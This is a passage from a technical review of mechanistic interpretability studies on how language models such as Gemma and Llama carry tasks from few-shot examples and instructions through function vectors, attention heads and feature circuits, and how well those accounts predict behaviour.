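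With only these links, the model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three of five tasks, but less than 60% on capitalising words and naming capital cities. Adding links from earlier examples to later ones raised every task to at least 90% with ten examples. The same circuits reached 90% in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

They then tested what passes from the examples to the last token. Substituting other correct examples of the same task didn't reduce performance, so the particular words don't matter. Substituting mismatched pairs, such as France with London, ruined performance on four tasks, but not on matching athletes to sports, where it was enough that each pair consisted of a person and a sport. They also replaced the information that determines how strongly the last token attends to each example, again using other correct prompts, and accuracy hardly changed.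 The heads therefore don't attend more to examples that resemble the new word, as they might if they worked by ordinary induction, though they may still use the repeated separator to find the answers.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, examined how the examples combine. They let the last token attend to only one example at a time, along with the new word, and extracted a function vector vᵢ for each. The vector for the whole prompt was close to a weighted sum,

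v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

with an average cosine of at least 0.925 between the two sides. Adding the reconstructed vector to a prompt without examples kept most of the original's effect. Part of this follows from the way attention works, since a single head's output is already a weighted average. But the algebra doesn't guarantee that one weight for each position will serve several heads and many prompts.

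A weighted sum would also explain a result in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026). In Llama 2 7B, each additional example between the fourth and the tenth changed the direction of the function vector less than the one before. If the vector is roughly an average, each new example will usually change it less as the number of examples grows.

The attention weight on an example depends on how clearly the example identifies the task. The example "put: put" fits both a past-tense task and a copying task, whereas "go: went" fits only the first. Wang and colleagues gave the model ten examples, of which three were unambiguous. In the intact model, those three received 61% of the attention that went to examples. When the researchers blocked information from passing between the examples, the three received 32%, close to an equal share.

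Earlier examples could improve the vector by changing where the heads attend or by changing what information they take from those positions. Wang and colleagues applied these two changes one at a time, in both orders, and averaged each one's contribution. For example, if the vector works 40% of the time with neither change, 60% with only the attention change, 45% with only the information change and 70% with both, then the attention change contributes an average of (20 + 25)/2 = 22.5 points and the information change (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5. In the real models, changes in attention usually contributed more, and more consistently.

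### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tested task vectors in three sizes of Gemma 3. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors from prompts with more examples worked better. The exceptions were counting colours and counting fruit in a list. For each of these, the vector taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of the full prompt's accuracy.

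Vectors taken from the colon just before the answer worked, but for most tasks those taken from other punctuation and labels in the prompt had almost no effect. Yet a probe could identify the task almost perfectly from any of these tokens. When the answer was several words long, the vector's influence often faded, and when each word required a different task, the vector usually produced only the first word.

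Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, predicted another limit from theory. They propose that a task vector acts like a single example blended from all the others. In a simplified transformer, one example with input b and output a can teach only the rule

x → (b · x)a

whose output is always a multiple of a. Now suppose a task has to turn x into y and also y into x. Both must then be multiples of a, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the rule to y gives c times what it gives for x, which is cy, or c²x. This has to equal x, so c is 1 or −1. The rule can therefore copy a vector or reverse it, but it cannot swap two vectors in general.

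They tested the prediction on Llama 7B with ten examples. For turning small letters into capitals, the prompt gave 100% accuracy and the vector 91%. In the other direction, the figures were 100% and 99%. When the task was to switch each letter's case, the prompt gave 100% but the vector only 55%, because the vector produced the right letter without reliably choosing the case. Vectors for copying and for opposites kept most of their accuracy, which is consistent with the theory if opposites lie roughly at x and −x.

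The failure does not prove the theory, because a vector that had picked up only one direction of the task would also be right about half the time. Either way, the model makes no mistakes when it reads the full prompt, so it must then be using something besides this one vector.

### Applying the task to a new word

Researchers know least about the last stage. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose their effect when added in late layers, which suggests that later components have to process them. Addition alone could not produce opposites, because if adding the same vector d turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", then 2d would be zero, and so would d.

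Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, used sparse autoencoders to identify some of the intermediate steps in Gemma 1 2B. One group of features was active almost entirely on the examples' answers and seemed to detect which task those answers completed. Another was active mainly on the arrow before each answer, which serves the same purpose as the colon in the prompt about opposites. Adding the features in this second group made the model perform the task. Removing the detecting features while holding attention fixed weakened the second group's activity for most tasks. The link was unusually weak for two tasks, naming people's professions and forming words such as "going".

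Circuits of 500 features preserved about 60% of the model's performance on average, where 0% is the performance with the whole circuit removed. The search left out the first ten of the model's 18 layers, so it could not cover the whole path.

For facts such as capital cities, there is a plausible account of what happens next. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) describes the answer's representation in some of these tasks as the sum of a task vector and a vector for the new word. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews evidence that MLP layers recall facts by responding to one feature and adding another, such as "in San Francisco" after "Golden Gate Bridge". So "France" and "capital city" together might cause an MLP to add "Paris". For few-shot prompts, this is a conjecture until someone identifies the MLP neurons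 that respond to the function vector and shows that the answer depends on them.

### What a new mechanist could accept

The table sorts the links by the kind of evidence for them.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Each example's answer takes in information about its input | Causally tested |
| Later examples take in information from earlier ones | Causally tested, but important only for some tasks |
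| A small set of heads brings the task to the last token | Causally tested by adding and removing their outputs |
| The examples' contributions add up | Observed, and partly tested by adding the reconstructed sum |
| Features that detect the task activate those that trigger it | Causally tested, with two weak cases |
| Many function-vector heads develop from induction heads | Observed |
| Later MLPs combine the task with the new word | Conjectured for few-shot prompts |

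A new mechanist could accept the attention heads as parts and moving information between tokens as their activity. Some of the organisation is also clear, since information moves between the examples mostly in the lower half of the model and to the last token mostly in the middle and upper layers. This account gives considerably more detail about the mechanism than a coordinate does.

But "carries the task" and "triggers the task" are still partly filler terms. Bakalova and colleagues traced information between positions without interpreting the individual heads or MLPs, and Wang and colleagues left open how later layers use the vector.

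It is also unclear which heads belong on the list. If a head is part of the mechanism, its output should change when the prompt changes, and changing that output should affect the answer. Todd and colleagues ranked heads by the second criterion. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks them by something closer to the first, how far a head's output on task prompts differs from its average output on ordinary text. For one of its tasks, the two rankings shared only two of their top ten heads. A head can respond to the examples without contributing much to the answer.

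### Instructions instead of examples

An instruction can set the same task as a list of examples, but it works through partly different attention heads. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". In the best models, adding these vectors to prompts without instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. But the 20 most influential heads for instructions and the 20 for examples had only seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. The top heads for instructions also had smaller individual effects, which suggests that instructions involve more of the model.

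Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone. But in some cases adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit may come just from a stronger intervention.

Davidson and colleagues also had to decide what to compare an instruction with, since it has no answers to shuffle. They tried strings of tokens to which the model assigned about equal probability, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. Replacing the instruction with a Wikipedia passage leaves the prompt without a task, whereas replacing it with another instruction only changes the task. The leading heads were broadly similar for all three comparisons, and the researchers averaged the results.

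Choosing an opposite is harder for an instruction to be agreeable. It could be an instruction to correct users, to be cold, or to answer independently, and the heads identified could differ depending on which is used. The result is also harder to score because agreeableness has no single right answer.

A persona is also harder to trace because it has to persist through a whole reply, whereas a function vector has to last for only a word or two. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the effect of a persona instruction varies from token to token, so researchers would have to trace the path at many points in the reply. The subtraction example is short enough to avoid this difficulty, but choosing a comparison is still a problem.

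### Does the extra detail improve prediction?

If tracing more of the path explains more, it should help researchers predict what the model will do with new kinds of prompt. The best test so far had a mixed result. Bakalova and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B past-tense prompts in which seven of the ten examples used verbs such as "put". The full model was right 95% of the time, but the simple circuit, which had scored 93% on ordinary past-tense prompts, fell to 56%. Linking each example to the next raised this only to 68%, and the researchers had to add several more kinds of link to reach 89.9%. Anyone using the simple circuit to predict the model's answers would have expected many mistakes that the model did not make.

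The failure led to a more precise account. The model might use the clear examples to work out which task the unclear ones belong to, or its representations of the clear examples might change when unclear ones are present. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the information coming from the clear examples with information from prompts in which every example was clear. Accuracy dropped sharply, even though the replacements showed the right task. Making the corresponding replacement for the unclear examples had little effect, which supports the second possibility.

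Dong and colleagues correctly predicted from their theory that a single vector would fail on two-way tasks, where the prompts themselves worked much better. That prediction was about an intervention, though. The finding about athletes and sports comes closer to predicting a prompting effect. If the model uses only the word types in that task, giving athletes the wrong sports in the examples should do little harm, whereas giving countries the wrong capitals should do a lot.

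The weighted sum also suggests predictions that the evidence-accumulation equation cannot make, because that equation includes the number of examples but not how informative each one is. For instance, two prompts with ten examples each should have different effects if one contains seven clear examples and the other contains three. But a researcher could add a term for the clarity of the examples to the equation without looking inside the model. The internal detail would improve prediction only if the attention each example receives could be used to tell which prompts will fail among those with the same number of clear examples.
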